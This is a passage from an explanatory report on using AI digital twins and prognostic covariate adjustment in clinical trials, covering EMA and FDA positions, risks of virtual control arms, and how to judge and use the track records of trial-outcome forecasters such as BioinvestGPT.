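In the made-up muscle-drug trial, with 100 people in each arm, untreated patients lose 10 points of strength on average. Suppose the drug arm happens to include a few more people who were going to decline quickly. The twins predict an average loss of 10.5 points in the drug arm and 9.5 in the placebo arm. At the end of the year, patients on the drug have lost 7.5 points and those on placebo have lost 10. The 2.5-point gap is just short of the 2.8 needed for significance.

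But people on the drug did 3 points better than predicted, and people on placebo did half a point worse. If *b* is 1, the adjusted gap is 3.5 points. The adjustment also removes some of the variation between patients, so with *r* = 0.5 the threshold falls to 2.4 points and the trial succeeds. The company must commit to the adjusted analysis in advance, as it must to the primary endpoint.

### One minus r squared

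Predictions with a correlation of *r* to outcomes account for a share *r*² of their variation. Adjusting for the predictions removes that share, so the variance of the estimated drug effect falls to (1 − *r*²) times its unadjusted value. With *r* = 0.5, it falls to 75% of that value.

A company can use this to enrol fewer people on placebo. With 200 people in each arm and no adjustment, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/200 + 1/200, or 0.01. With 200 people on the drug, *n* on placebo and *r* = 0.5, it is proportional to 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/*n*). The variances are equal when *n* is 120, so the placebo arm can have 80 fewer people without losing precision.

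Cutting both arms to 150 people would reduce enrollment by 100 instead of 80. A company might still prefer to cut only the placebo arm, because each volunteer would then have a 62.5% chance of getting the drug, which makes recruitment easier.

The other choice is to keep the trial the same size and gain power. The table shows both options, and its last column uses the muscle trial with a true effect of 4 points.

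| Correlation (*r*) | Variance left | Placebo patients needed alongside 200 on the drug | Power of the muscle trial at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 167 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 145 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 120 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 69 | 98% |

Because the correlation is squared, mediocre predictions help very little. A model with *r* = 0.3 removes 9% of the variance, compared with 25% for a model with *r* = 0.5.

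For HARBOR, a simple comparison of averages would have had a 47% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With *r* = 0.5, the chance would have been 59%. But a model must be trained on data from past placebo patients, and earlier trials had timed hand opening by video in few people with myotonic dystrophy. MARINA's placebo group had ten people. So the method is hardest to use in trials of rare diseases with new endpoints, which also have the most trouble finding enough participants.

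### What happens when the twin is wrong

A poor model does little damage in PROCOVA, because researchers still assign patients at random and measure everyone's real outcome. If the twins overestimate everyone's decline by 5 points, the error is the same in both arms and cancels out. If they exaggerate the differences between patients, the regression compensates with a smaller *b*. If the predictions are useless, *b* comes out close to zero, and the result is about what it would have been without them.

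The regression can scale the whole prediction up or down, but it can't change how much weight the model gives to age compared with, say, starting strength. EMA pointed out that a simpler analysis, which estimates those weights from the new trial, might do better if the new participants differ from the old ones. Wrong weights reduce precision, but they don't make a useless drug look effective.

Using a smaller placebo arm can raise the rate of false positives. According to EMA, the method keeps this rate at the intended level if the arms are equal in size or if outcomes vary equally in both. A trial with 200 people on the drug and 120 on placebo doesn't meet the first condition. If the standard deviation after adjustment were 7 points on the drug and 10 on placebo, the trial wouldn't meet the second either, and a drug with no average effect would produce a significant difference about 7% of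 the time instead of 5%. Statisticians can correct for this by using a standard error that allows for unequal variation.

The situation is very different if the company drops the placebo arm and compares treated patients with their twins. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) calls the predicted outcomes in such a trial virtual controls. Yang, a statistician at AbbVie, uses "digital twin" more broadly than Unlearn does, for anything from a single prediction per patient to a fully simulated trial.

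Suppose a company gives the muscle drug to 100 people and has no placebo arm. The model, trained on older trials, predicts that untreated patients will lose 10 points on average. But physiotherapy has improved since those trials, and untreated patients now lose only 7, so a drug that does nothing will seem to save 3 points. With *r* = 0.5, the company would find a statistically significant benefit about 93% of the time. With 1,000 people, it would almost certainly do so.

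As Yang notes, good predictions for past patients don't guarantee that this error is small, and the trial can't reveal it without a real control group. Biogen, for example, reported a high placebo response in its litifilimab trials. If it had replaced the placebo arms with twins trained on placebo patients from earlier trials, it could easily have credited the extra improvement to the drug.

A company can also keep a small placebo arm and add virtual controls to it as if they were extra patients. This is less risky than having no placebo arm, but it differs from PROCOVA, which never counts predictions as patients.

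### Results in Alzheimer's disease

Unlearn started with Alzheimer's disease, where conditions for digital twins were unusually good. In its submission to EMA, the company cited placebo data from more than 150 randomised trials since the 1990s and said that standard care and the usual endpoints had barely changed in 17 years.

*Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) tested a version of the method for trials that measure patients repeatedly. The researchers took a finished Alzheimer's trial with 402 people in the analysis, randomly removed some participants from both arms, and ran the adjusted analysis on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times.

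On ADAS-Cog11, a test of memory and thinking, 334 people were enough to match the precision of the original 402, a 17% reduction. On CDR-SB, a rating of how well patients manage in daily life, the reduction was 13%. The estimated drug effect on ADAS-Cog11 moved from −0.035 to 0.160 points, but the standard error was about one point, so neither estimate was detectably different from zero.

Yang cites a separate reanalysis of AWARE, another Alzheimer's trial, in which adjusting for digital twins lowered the unexplained variance by about 9–15%. Under the formula, a correlation of 0.30 to 0.39 would produce that reduction. A placebo arm of 200 could then shrink to between 148 and 167 people, which is useful but well short of the reduction to 120 in the example above.

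Both tests used trials that had already finished. Predictions might be less accurate in a new trial, because drugs that slow Alzheimer's disease have reached the market since 2022 and standard care has changed since most of the placebo data were collected. EMA had warned that changes in treatment could make predictions from historical data less reliable.

### What EMA endorsed

EMA's committee for human medicines adopted its opinion on 15 September 2022. The committee called PROCOVA an acceptable approach for a clinical trial's primary analysis, which decides whether the trial succeeded. It agreed that the method could increase power or precision, and that companies could in principle use it to justify a smaller trial.

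The committee approved the regression that uses the predictions of Unlearn's AI, but it did not endorse the AI itself. The regression is a special case of analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which statisticians have long used to adjust trials for things like age and starting score. The committee declined to qualify any standard procedure for building the model because it couldn't foresee whether a model would predict well in every disease.

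The benefit is also smaller in that comparison. Most trials of a strength score would adjust for each patient's starting strength anyway. If starting strength alone has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and the twin has 0.5, the twin reduces the variance from 84% to 75% of its original value, so the required sample falls by 11% instead of 25%. EMA accordingly wants companies to justify choosing PROCOVA over ordinary ANCOVA. According to the opinion, the twin should have an advantage when the relationship between the starting measurements and the outcome isn't a straight line. In simulations described in *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023), adjusting for the twin's prediction gave smaller errors than other methods in all six settings tested.

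The endorsement also covers only continuous outcomes, meaning measurements on a scale, such as HARBOR's hand opening time. It would not cover the heart trials, which counted events, or the TOPAZ lupus trials, in which each patient either responded or didn't. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) extends the method to yes-or-no outcomes by having the twin predict each participant's probability of an event on placebo, but EMA's opinion doesn't cover this extension.

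Owkin announced that EMA had given it a letter of support, which is weaker than a qualification, for two models that predict how long cancer patients will live. Owkin proposes using them to adjust randomised trials in mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, and in liver cancer after surgery.

EMA set other limits. A smaller trial must still be big enough for its other purposes, such as detecting side effects. Statisticians shouldn't use the main PROCOVA analysis to estimate effects in subgroups, so it would not have shown whether Wainua works differently in patients on a stabiliser. Developers also have to guard against overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't recur in new patients. EMA supports measuring *r* on separate data, and Unlearn's handbook explains how to reduce the measured value further before using it to plan a trial.

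### The FDA's answer

Unlearn also applied to an FDA pilot programme for new drug development methods. The agency rejected the application because its guidance on adjusting for patient characteristics already covered PROCOVA. Fisher (2024) published the agency's full comments on Unlearn's website in *US FDA comments on Unlearn’s PROCOVA methodology*.

Fisher presented them as confirmation that the method is acceptable, and they do support that. The FDA agreed with EMA that PROCOVA is a special case of ANCOVA, and wrote that adjusting for a prediction is valid if the model comes from independent data and the company specifies the adjustment in advance. But it also wrote that the method "may or may not" be more precise than traditional adjustment, and recommended caution about smaller trials because the correlation in a new trial may be lower than in the old data.

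An example supports the FDA's caution. Suppose a company expects *r* = 0.5 and plans a trial with 200 people on the drug and 120 on placebo, which should give 80% power. The power falls to 72% if *r* is actually 0.3, and to 68% if the predictions are useless. With 200 people in each arm, as the FDA's advice would suggest, the power would be 84% with *r* = 0.3 and 80% with useless predictions. It is therefore safest to ignore digital twins when choosing the size of the trial, but this gives up the smaller placebo group that makes them attractive to companies.

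This may be one reason why the method has not spread far. European regulators met with industry statisticians in May 2026, more than three and a half years after EMA's opinion. The regulators said they had seen only a few submissions that combine several measurements into one prognostic score, and not many that use machine learning, according to notes published by EFSPI (2026), a federation of drug industry statisticians.

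### Rules for other models

PROCOVA was easy for regulators to accept because it fits within a method they already knew. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on other uses of AI. Its main idea, Yang explains, is that a company should match its evidence for a model to the risk of relying on it. That risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

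The same software can therefore need little evidence for one purpose and a great deal for another. If a company uses a simulation of patient records to choose entry criteria and then runs a randomised trial, a bad simulation mostly wastes the company's money. If the company offers the same simulation as evidence that the drug works, a mistake could put a useless drug on the market. Yang rates replacing a real placebo arm with a virtual one near the top of both scales when a company seeks approval based on the result.

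The guidance was still a draft when Yang wrote in November 2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among FDA leaders had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. In 2026 the FDA and EMA issued joint principles for good AI practice in drug development. Yang notes that neither these principles nor the 2025 draft endorses any particular use of digital twins.

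ICH M15, a separate guideline from June 2026, covers model-informed drug development, the use of mathematical models to help choose doses and plan trials. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators in the US, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on common standards, issued the guideline. The 2024 draft of M15 used much the same test of risk as the FDA's draft on AI.

Also in June, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of measures to speed up trials and bring more of them back to the United States. In two of the accompanying drafts, the FDA treats doses and benefits differently.

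One is about choosing the dose for the first people who take a new drug. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) says it covers quantitative systems pharmacology, a kind of mechanistic model that links the amount of drug in the body to its effects on cells and tissues. This is the closest the FDA's recent proposals come to the biological simulation that BioinvestGPT describes. But doctors in a Phase 1 trial watch the volunteers closely and can stop if the model turns out to be wrong. Models also tend to be better at this part of the problem, as the pelacarsen calculation showed.

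The other draft sets out when a company can rely on one rigorous, well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence to show that a drug works, as RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* reported. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit in one trial, but only about a 0.06% chance of doing so in two, so the confirmatory evidence has to make up for the lack of a second trial. Even if a company persuaded the FDA to count a simulation as part of that evidence, it would still need the real trial.

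### SURPASS and the "path" for predictive AI

A week before the Reuters story on virtual trials, the US government announced another programme. Beasley wrote that a federal health official thought it could help create a path for predictive AI in clinical development if it succeeded. She didn't name it, but it was almost certainly SURPASS (Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials), which HHS launched on 30 September.

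SURPASS will pay teams to test new kinds of trial over five years. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) reported that each team must include a company with a drug to test, and will probably also include a firm that predicts drug outcomes by computer. The programme is looking for trials without separate phases, analysis of data as it comes in, and more automation. Its manager, Daria Fedyukina, said there was no reason not to aim for a tenfold cut in the cost of developing a drug, but said the savings were hard to quantify.

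*HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reported that three related projects would deal with enrolment, data infrastructure and patient support. The government wants to compete with countries such as China and Australia, which have attracted many early trials.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which runs SURPASS, funds research and doesn't approve drugs. The FDA helped to plan the programme, and Fedyukina said there would be no surprises for regulators. But nothing announced so far changes what a company has to prove. For a firm like BioinvestGPT, the most valuable part may be the chance to forecast real trials where the FDA can see the forecasts, if the teams record them in advance.

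Doctors for America, a group that takes no money from drug companies, criticizes the plans in *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026). The group argues that trials with fewer people, or with simulated control data, could miss harms until a drug is in wide use. It also objects that the government has not explained how it will validate the models, and it opposes secret algorithms in drug approval.

The worry about missed harms is well founded. In HORIZON, 19 of the 4,157 people on pelacarsen had anaphylaxis. If only 200 people had taken the drug, there would have been a 40% chance of seeing no cases. A simulation of Lp(a) and arteries would not have revealed this risk, because its builders would have had no reason to include allergic reactions. Shrinking only the placebo arm is less dangerous in this respect because just as many people still take the drug, but it leaves fewer untreated patients for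 comparison.

It is less clear that SURPASS will replace human controls with simulated ones. Owens describes a search for proposals, and the teams haven't yet said what they will do. The request for published validation criteria is reasonable either way, and the criteria would also help companies with good models.

The FDA's own projects mostly concern how trials start and run. On 15 September, FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot to start first-in-human trials sooner. In April it had asked for comments on a different pilot, which would use AI to speed up early trials and improve decisions in them, according to Mondaq's *FDA makes moves to modernize drug development clinical trial paradigm*. Companies and academics replied that the agency should first explain the AI pilot's purpose and how it would measure success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives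 for early-phase clinical trials*.

### Where the line runs

Regulators are most willing to accept a model when data from real patients will reveal its errors, or when those errors can't make a drug look better than it is.

| Use of the model | What shows whether the drug works | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a randomised trial for predicted outcomes | Real patients in both arms | EMA endorses it for continuous outcomes; FDA says existing guidance covers it |
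| Choosing the first human dose | Later trials | FDA draft guidance |
| Planning a trial's size, entry criteria or endpoint | The trial itself | An established use of simulation |
| Replacing the placebo arm | Real patients on the drug, simulated ones on placebo | No general endorsement; needs very strong evidence |
| Replacing the whole trial | The model alone | Not accepted as proof that a new drug works |

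Yang considers fully simulated trials most useful for early exploration and for designing Phase 2 and 3 trials. None of the regulatory milestones Yang lists allows a company to use a fully simulated trial as proof of a drug's benefit. If regulators had accepted BioinvestGPT's July forecast for pelacarsen as proof, they would have approved a drug with no detectable benefit.

These rules apply to companies that want to sell a drug. If a simulation predicts that a drug will fail, the company can abandon it without a regulator's permission, and no regulator will check whether the simulation was reliable.

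## How much the record shows and when a forecast should stop a trial

A company that cancels a trial because of a forecast has to judge the forecaster for itself, but BioinvestGPT's public record is short. In October Beasley counted five correct forecasts out of six. BioinvestGPT also correctly forecast litifilimab's two failures in systemic lupus, which brings the record to seven out of eight, or six out of seven if the two identical trials count as one. The zasocitinib forecasts are still unresolved.

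| Tally | 95% interval for the true accuracy | Chance that a coin does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 36% to nearly 100% | 11% |
| 6 of 7 | 42% to nearly 100% | 6% |
| 7 of 8 | 47% to nearly 100% | 3.5% |

The intervals are very wide. A forecaster who is right only 36% of the time in the long run would still get at least five out of six forecasts right about one time in forty.

With so few trials, one judgement call makes a big difference. If a strict judge scored the Wainua forecast of "a weak clinical benefit" as wrong, the tally would drop to five out of seven, and coin flips would do at least that well 23% of the time. The ten forecasts for Nordic drugmakers that the company gave to Dagens Industri will add evidence. But even if eight of them come true, bringing the total to 14 out of 17, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 96%.

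### Why a coin is too weak a rival

Nobody who follows the drug industry would forecast trials by tossing a coin. The public evidence already favoured both vaccines, for example.

About 55% of Phase 3 programmes succeed, so a simple forecast from base rates would predict success every time. It would have been right about only two of the first six trials, and BioinvestGPT clearly beat it. But always predicting failure would have been right about five of the seven trials, just one fewer than BioinvestGPT. Although there was no good reason to choose that rule in advance, its score shows that seven trials are too few to prove much.

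A better comparison uses the odds that informed people would have given each drug. Barclays put del-desiran's chance of success at 60%. The other odds in this table are guesses based on the earlier trials and on how surprised people were by the results.

| Product | Assumed chance of success | Forecast | Chance that the forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX-31 | 85% | Success | 85% |
| Melanoma vaccine | 80% | Success | 80% |
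| Pelacarsen | 65% | Success | 65% |
| Ziltivekimab | 50% | Failure | 50% |
| Del-desiran | 60% | Failure | 40% |
| Wainua | 65% | Failure | 35% |

If these odds were accurate, someone who made the same six forecasts by guessing would get at least five right about 20% of the time. That is nearly twice the 11% chance with coin flips, because three of the forecasts would probably have come true anyway.

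A model that is right 80% of the time would be about four times as likely as someone with no special knowledge to match BioinvestGPT's first six results, in which only the pelacarsen forecast was wrong. For a reader who thought in July that one in ten such start-ups had a model that good, these results should raise the chance that BioinvestGPT has one from 10% to about 30%. That is a substantial increase, but the company would still be more likely than not to lack such a model.

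Share prices can also give rough odds of a trial's success, as they did for the melanoma vaccine. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) uses them in much the same way to estimate whether a takeover will go through. Those estimates need correcting because prices after a failed deal vary so much. Drug trials are harder still, because the price after success is also a guess.

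### The founders' earlier record

The Lovetrues had published a much longer list of forecasts before they founded BioinvestGPT. *Prospectively validated disease-agnostic predictive medicine with augmented intelligence* (Lovetrue and Lovetrue, 2022) covers 265 forecasts of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. By the cut-off date, 157 of the trials had results, and the forecasts were correct for 82.8% of those.

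According to the preprint, the forecaster was a person who spent eight years learning biology from public papers and databases, using methods adapted from the training of neural networks. The resulting model is "necessarily hosted in a human brain", and the Lovetrues argue that a single brain works better than a team. In a revised version that April, *Prospectively validated augmented intelligence for disease-agnostic predictions of clinical success* (Lovetrue and Lovetrue, 2022), they called the model a "virtual patient". Beasley describes BioinvestGPT's platform as AI and doesn't mention the earlier work, so it is unclear how much the two have in common.

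The percentages in the preprint imply these counts:

| | Trial succeeded | Trial failed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast success | 82 | 18 |
| Forecast failure | 9 | 48 |

Always predicting success would have been right 58% of the time, so 82.8% is a big improvement. If the forecasts really were public in advance, as the Lovetrues say, and the scoring was fair, this is much stronger evidence of skill than six out of seven. Both authors worked for Demiurge Technologies, which funded the study, and owned shares in it. Another 108 forecasts still had no result, and companies tend to publish failures later.

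The preprint's headline claim of an "11.4-fold improvement" over experts comes from dividing 90.1% by 7.9%. The first figure is the share of successful trials that the model had forecast to succeed, and the second is the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval. These figures measure different things, and someone who predicted success every time would score 100% on the first.

The cancer results are much weaker than the overall figure. The model was right about 37 of 48 cancer trials, or 77.1%. But the reported scores imply that 36 of the 48 succeeded and that the model recognised only 5 of the 12 failures. Always predicting success would have done almost as well. The Lovetrues wrote that failures in cancer are so common that they are "no longer interesting", but a company deciding whether to cancel a trial needs to know about them. The model did much better outside cancer and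 infectious disease, getting about 53 of 60 trials right, compared with 37 for always predicting success.

### Scoring confidence

BioinvestGPT's published forecasts don't include probabilities, so readers can't calculate their Brier score, which Fezzi used for the language models. The score measures the squared error between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

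Suppose two forecasters both expect del-desiran to fail and pelacarsen to succeed. The cautious one is 60% sure of each prediction, and the confident one is 95% sure.

| | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success given to del-desiran | 40% | 5% |
| Penalty after it failed | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| Chance of success given to pelacarsen | 60% | 95% |
| Penalty after it failed | 0.60² = 0.36 | 0.95² = 0.9025 |
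| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Each forecaster was right once, but the confident one has a far worse score. Both did worse than someone who said 50% both times, who would score 0.25. Confidence improves a forecaster's score only if they are usually right. If both were right five times out of six, the confident forecaster would do better, scoring 0.15 against 0.19 for the cautious one.

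A low Brier score can be misleading. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a constant forecast can score well when one outcome is much more common than the other. If only 5% of events happen, saying 5% every time gives a score of about 0.05. The paper therefore also checks whether the stated probabilities match how often events happen and whether the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gave every Phase 3 trial a 55% chance would do well on the first check but would not help anyone choose between drugs.

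The score should also be compared with that of a good rival forecast, because a score that sounds excellent alone may still be the worse of the two. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports that the best language model scored 0.095 on 4,974 questions about future events, where lower is better. That was 25% worse than an existing outside forecast, which scored 0.076 on the same questions. Combining the two beat the outside forecast by about 3%. Similarly, a drugmaker might get a little more from a simulation by using it to adjust its own estimate than by using it alone.

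Industry success rates are too easy to beat for this purpose. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) used past neuroscience trials to test a model that reads trial descriptions. The model's average Brier score was 39.9% lower than that of industry success rates, and it gave the better forecast for 70% of trials.

### A test that would settle the matter

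The public can't see every forecast BioinvestGPT has made. Beasley wrote that the company had made predictions for "a wide range of trials", but she scored only six.

The same problem arises across companies. If ten start-ups each forecast six trials by tossing coins, there is a 69% chance that at least one gets five or more right, and that company is the most likely to make the news. Novadiscovery, which simulates trials, correctly forecast the result of AstraZeneca's lung cancer trial FLAURA2, and its investor Debiopharm announced the success. The company said it could have chosen nearly any Phase 3 trial. One announced success is hard to interpret without knowing how many other forecasts the company made.

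In a fair test, someone other than the forecaster would choose the trials. The organisers of a competition like CT Open could list every Phase 3 trial in several diseases that should report within two years. BioinvestGPT would then give the probability that each trial meets its primary endpoint and an expected effect size. The organisers would decide beforehand how to score a trial in which one dose works and another doesn't, and how to handle trials that end early. A text model and a panel of analysts would answer the same questions.

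The company could keep its forecasts secret until the results come out and still prove when it made them by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of forecasts. Changing even one number in the file would change the code. The company should publish only one hash for the whole list, because if it published fifty hashes for different lists, it could later reveal only the most accurate one.

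It should also fix the version of the model and the number of runs. Fezzi ran language models six times on the same 150 cancer trials. Most models' answers varied by about two percentage points between runs, but DeepSeek's jumped between 0% and 100% for about a fifth of the trials. A company could keep rerunning a model like that until it gave the answer people wanted. Overconfidence is easier to correct. When Fezzi adjusted DeepSeek's probabilities to match how often trials finished, its Brier score improved from 0.223 to 0.148.

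The number of trials needed depends mostly on the rival. For a model that is right 80% of the time, these numbers would give an 80% chance of showing that it is better:

| Rival's accuracy | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin) | about 20 |
| 55% (always predicting success) | about 30 |
| 65% (perhaps a well-read analyst) | about 70 |
| 70% | about 150 |

These figures assume that the rival's accuracy is known. Measuring it on the same trials would raise the number of trials needed from 70 to roughly 85 to 120, so about 100 is a sensible target. That is feasible, since the Lovetrues collected 157 results in a two-year study.

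A smaller advantage would take many more trials to demonstrate. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a skilled forecaster's edge over a busy prediction market is only 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. If the gap between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across trials (a guess), detecting an edge of 0.03 would take about 200 trials, and detecting an edge of 0.01 about 1,800.

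### When should a company cancel?

Suppose a model passed such a test and is right 80% of the time, both for trials that would succeed and for trials that would fail. In 100 Phase 3 trials with the usual 55% success rate, its forecasts would look like this:

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast success | 44 | 9 | 53 |
| Forecast failure | 11 | 36 | 47 |

Of the 47 drugs forecast to fail, 11 would succeed, or 23.4%. If a trial costs $300 million and success is worth $2 billion to the company after all later costs and risks, running one of these trials earns 0.234 × $2 billion − $300 million, or about $170 million on average, so the company should run the trial despite the forecast.

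The break-even chance of success is 300/2,000, or 15%. The answer flips if any one of the assumptions changes enough:

| Assumption | Cancelling becomes better when it is |
|---|---|
| Success is worth $2 billion | below about $1.3 billion |
| The trial costs $300 million | above about $470 million |
| The model is right 80% of the time | above about 87% |
| 55% of such trials succeed | below about 41% |

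In the Lovetrues' 2022 record, nine of the 57 trials they forecast to fail succeeded, or 16%, which is just above the break-even rate. With these costs, running such a trial would earn about $16 million on average on a $300 million investment.

Many trials are much cheaper than the one in the example. Yu cites a median cost of $21.4 million for Phase 3. At that price, a company with a drug that could be worth $2 billion should cancel only if the chance of success is below about 1%, and the model would need to be right 99% of the time to justify cancelling. Cheap trials often test less valuable drugs, though, and a trial like HORIZON, with 8,350 people followed for years, must cost far more than the median.

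Forecasts are more useful for choosing between drugs. If a company has two equally promising drugs and can afford only one trial, it can pick the one with a forecast of success. That drug has an 83% chance of success, and its trial earns about $1.36 billion on average, compared with $170 million for a drug with a forecast of failure. A buyer can also use a forecast to decide how much to offer for a drug. The right to run the trial in the example is worth $800 million without a forecast and $170 million after a forecast of failure, so the buyer should still make an offer, but a much lower one.

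The company can also run the trial with a planned stopping point. Suppose an independent committee reviews the data halfway through, after the company has spent $150 million, and would stop 70% of failing trials but only 5% of successful ones. For a drug with a forecast of failure, this raises the average gain from about $170 million to about $230 million. The forecast then gives the company a reason to check early, and the committee uses data from real patients to decide whether the trial continues. Running similar trials one after the other also helps, and might have spared the 561 people in TOPAZ-2.

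### Is it ethical to run a trial that will probably fail?

Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, asked Beasley whether it was still ethical to expose patients to a trial that would most likely fail. He expects the answer to become no within about three years, but said human trials would always be necessary. His company sells simulations that help drugmakers decide which trials to run, so it would benefit if people agreed with him.

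His standard would rule out most of today's early drug testing, because the typical Phase 2 trial will probably fail.

Doctors usually apply a different standard called equipoise, under which researchers may assign patients to treatments at random only while experts are genuinely uncertain which is better. The odds don't have to be even. A 23% chance that a drug works can leave plenty of uncertainty, especially if the drug's harms seem mild. A forecast could end equipoise only if experts had good reason to believe it, and a record of six out of seven isn't a good enough reason.

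Equipoise also concerns whether the drug helps, not whether the trial will succeed, which is what the forecasts predict. HARBOR had only about an even chance of detecting a modest benefit from del-desiran. If a simulation predicts failure because a trial is too small, the ethical response is to enrol more people or choose a better endpoint. Otherwise, patients would take risks in a trial that probably can't show whether the drug helps.

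Trials can harm participants, as the allergic reactions to pelacarsen and the apparent stroke in MARINA show. These cases count against the Lovetrues' 2022 claim that wrongly forecasting success matters little because trials can fail "without doing harm to patients". A trial can also burden participants when the drug itself is harmless. People in HARBOR, including those who then got a placebo, had to stop taking medicines for their stiff muscles.

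The strongest argument for running doubtful trials is that some patients have no good treatment. Someone with myotonic dystrophy may reasonably want a one in four chance at a drug that works, and may also want to help the next generation of patients. If a company has a credible forecast of failure, it should tell the ethics board, and volunteers should hear about it before they sign up. Beca's concern is much more persuasive when patients would have to give up a good treatment to join.

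Cancelling trials also does hidden harm. A company that followed the model's forecasts in the example would cancel 47 trials and avoid 36 failures. Its success rate would rise from 55% to 83%, so the model would seem very successful. But 11 of the 55 useful drugs would never reach patients, and no one would know which ones. The Lovetrues similarly considered it worse to wrongly forecast failure than to wrongly forecast success, because a wrong forecast of failure denies patients a benefit and the company its revenue.

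A company that cancels a trial because of a forecast also never learns whether the forecast was right. Once companies cancel every trial that a model predicts will fail, they can check only its predictions of success. Retraining the model on the trials that still run could make the problem worse. *AI Models for Predicting Clinical Trial Success* warns that trial databases already contain too many successes and too many trials from Western countries, and that models trained on them can amplify the imbalance. To keep checking a model, companies would have to run some of the trials it predicts will fail. Forecasts about competitors' trials are a cheaper source of evidence, since the competitor will usually run the trial anyway.

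### Who uses the forecasts now

Drugmakers are still only "dipping their toes" into trial modelling, according to McKinsey's Alex Devereson. Investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, according to McKinsey figures cited by KSL. Most of that money goes to areas such as designing molecules, where the technology works best, and less goes to proving that drugs work.

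Companies that sell or build forecasts describe several uses. BiopharmaTrend reports that QuantHealth's customers test trial designs and decide which drugs to develop. Formation Bio buys drugs that are in human trials or nearly ready for them. *Introducing Delphi* describes the model the company built to estimate the chance that a drug will meet its primary endpoint. GATC Health markets a risk report to biotech companies, investors and insurers. An executive compares it to a FICO score, the American credit rating, in Fierce Biotech's *GATC Health unveils AI-powered risk tool to predict clinical trial success*. Lenders can check credit scores against millions of loans, but there are far fewer drug trials to check forecasts against.

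There is little evidence yet that AI improves clinical trials. Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026) reviewed the research and found no prospective study that showed better outcomes. The best randomised evidence was for checking whether cancer patients qualify for a trial, a much simpler task than forecasting its result. People using AI assessed 76.1% of patient charts correctly, compared with 71.5% for people working without it. Saram also found that several widely repeated claims about AI making trials faster and cheaper had no original source. Saram sells AI software to the drug industry, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

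Investors are likely customers because a forecast can be worth more to them than to the drugmaker. Suppose a company's shares would rise 20% if a trial succeeds, and their price reflects a 55% chance of success. The shares should then fall about 24% if the trial fails. If the model that is right 80% of the time forecasts failure, an investor who bets against the shares makes about 14% on average. The drugmaker in the earlier example should continue its trial despite the same forecast.

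Borfitz reported in 2023 that Insilico was offering inClinico to investors to examine small biotech companies and to bet on shares likely to jump by 40–50%. But a correct forecast doesn't guarantee a profit. An investor who bet against Biogen because of the litifilimab forecast would have been right about systemic lupus and still lost money, because the success in skin lupus lifted the shares, according to International Business Times.

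Trading also gives forecasters a reason to mislead people. A firm that has bet against a company's shares can publish a forecast of failure and profit if the shares fall on the news, even if the forecast is wrong. A firm that simulates trials for drugmakers may also see confidential data. Trading on those data, or selling investors forecasts based on them, could amount to insider trading. Beasley's story doesn't say whether BioinvestGPT or its clients trade on its forecasts. Anyone who publishes a forecast about a listed company should disclose any bets on its shares alongside the forecast.

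A published forecast of failure can help cause the failure. If patients read it and decide not to enrol, or drop out, the trial loses statistical power. The forecaster would then get credit for a failure that the forecast had made more likely.
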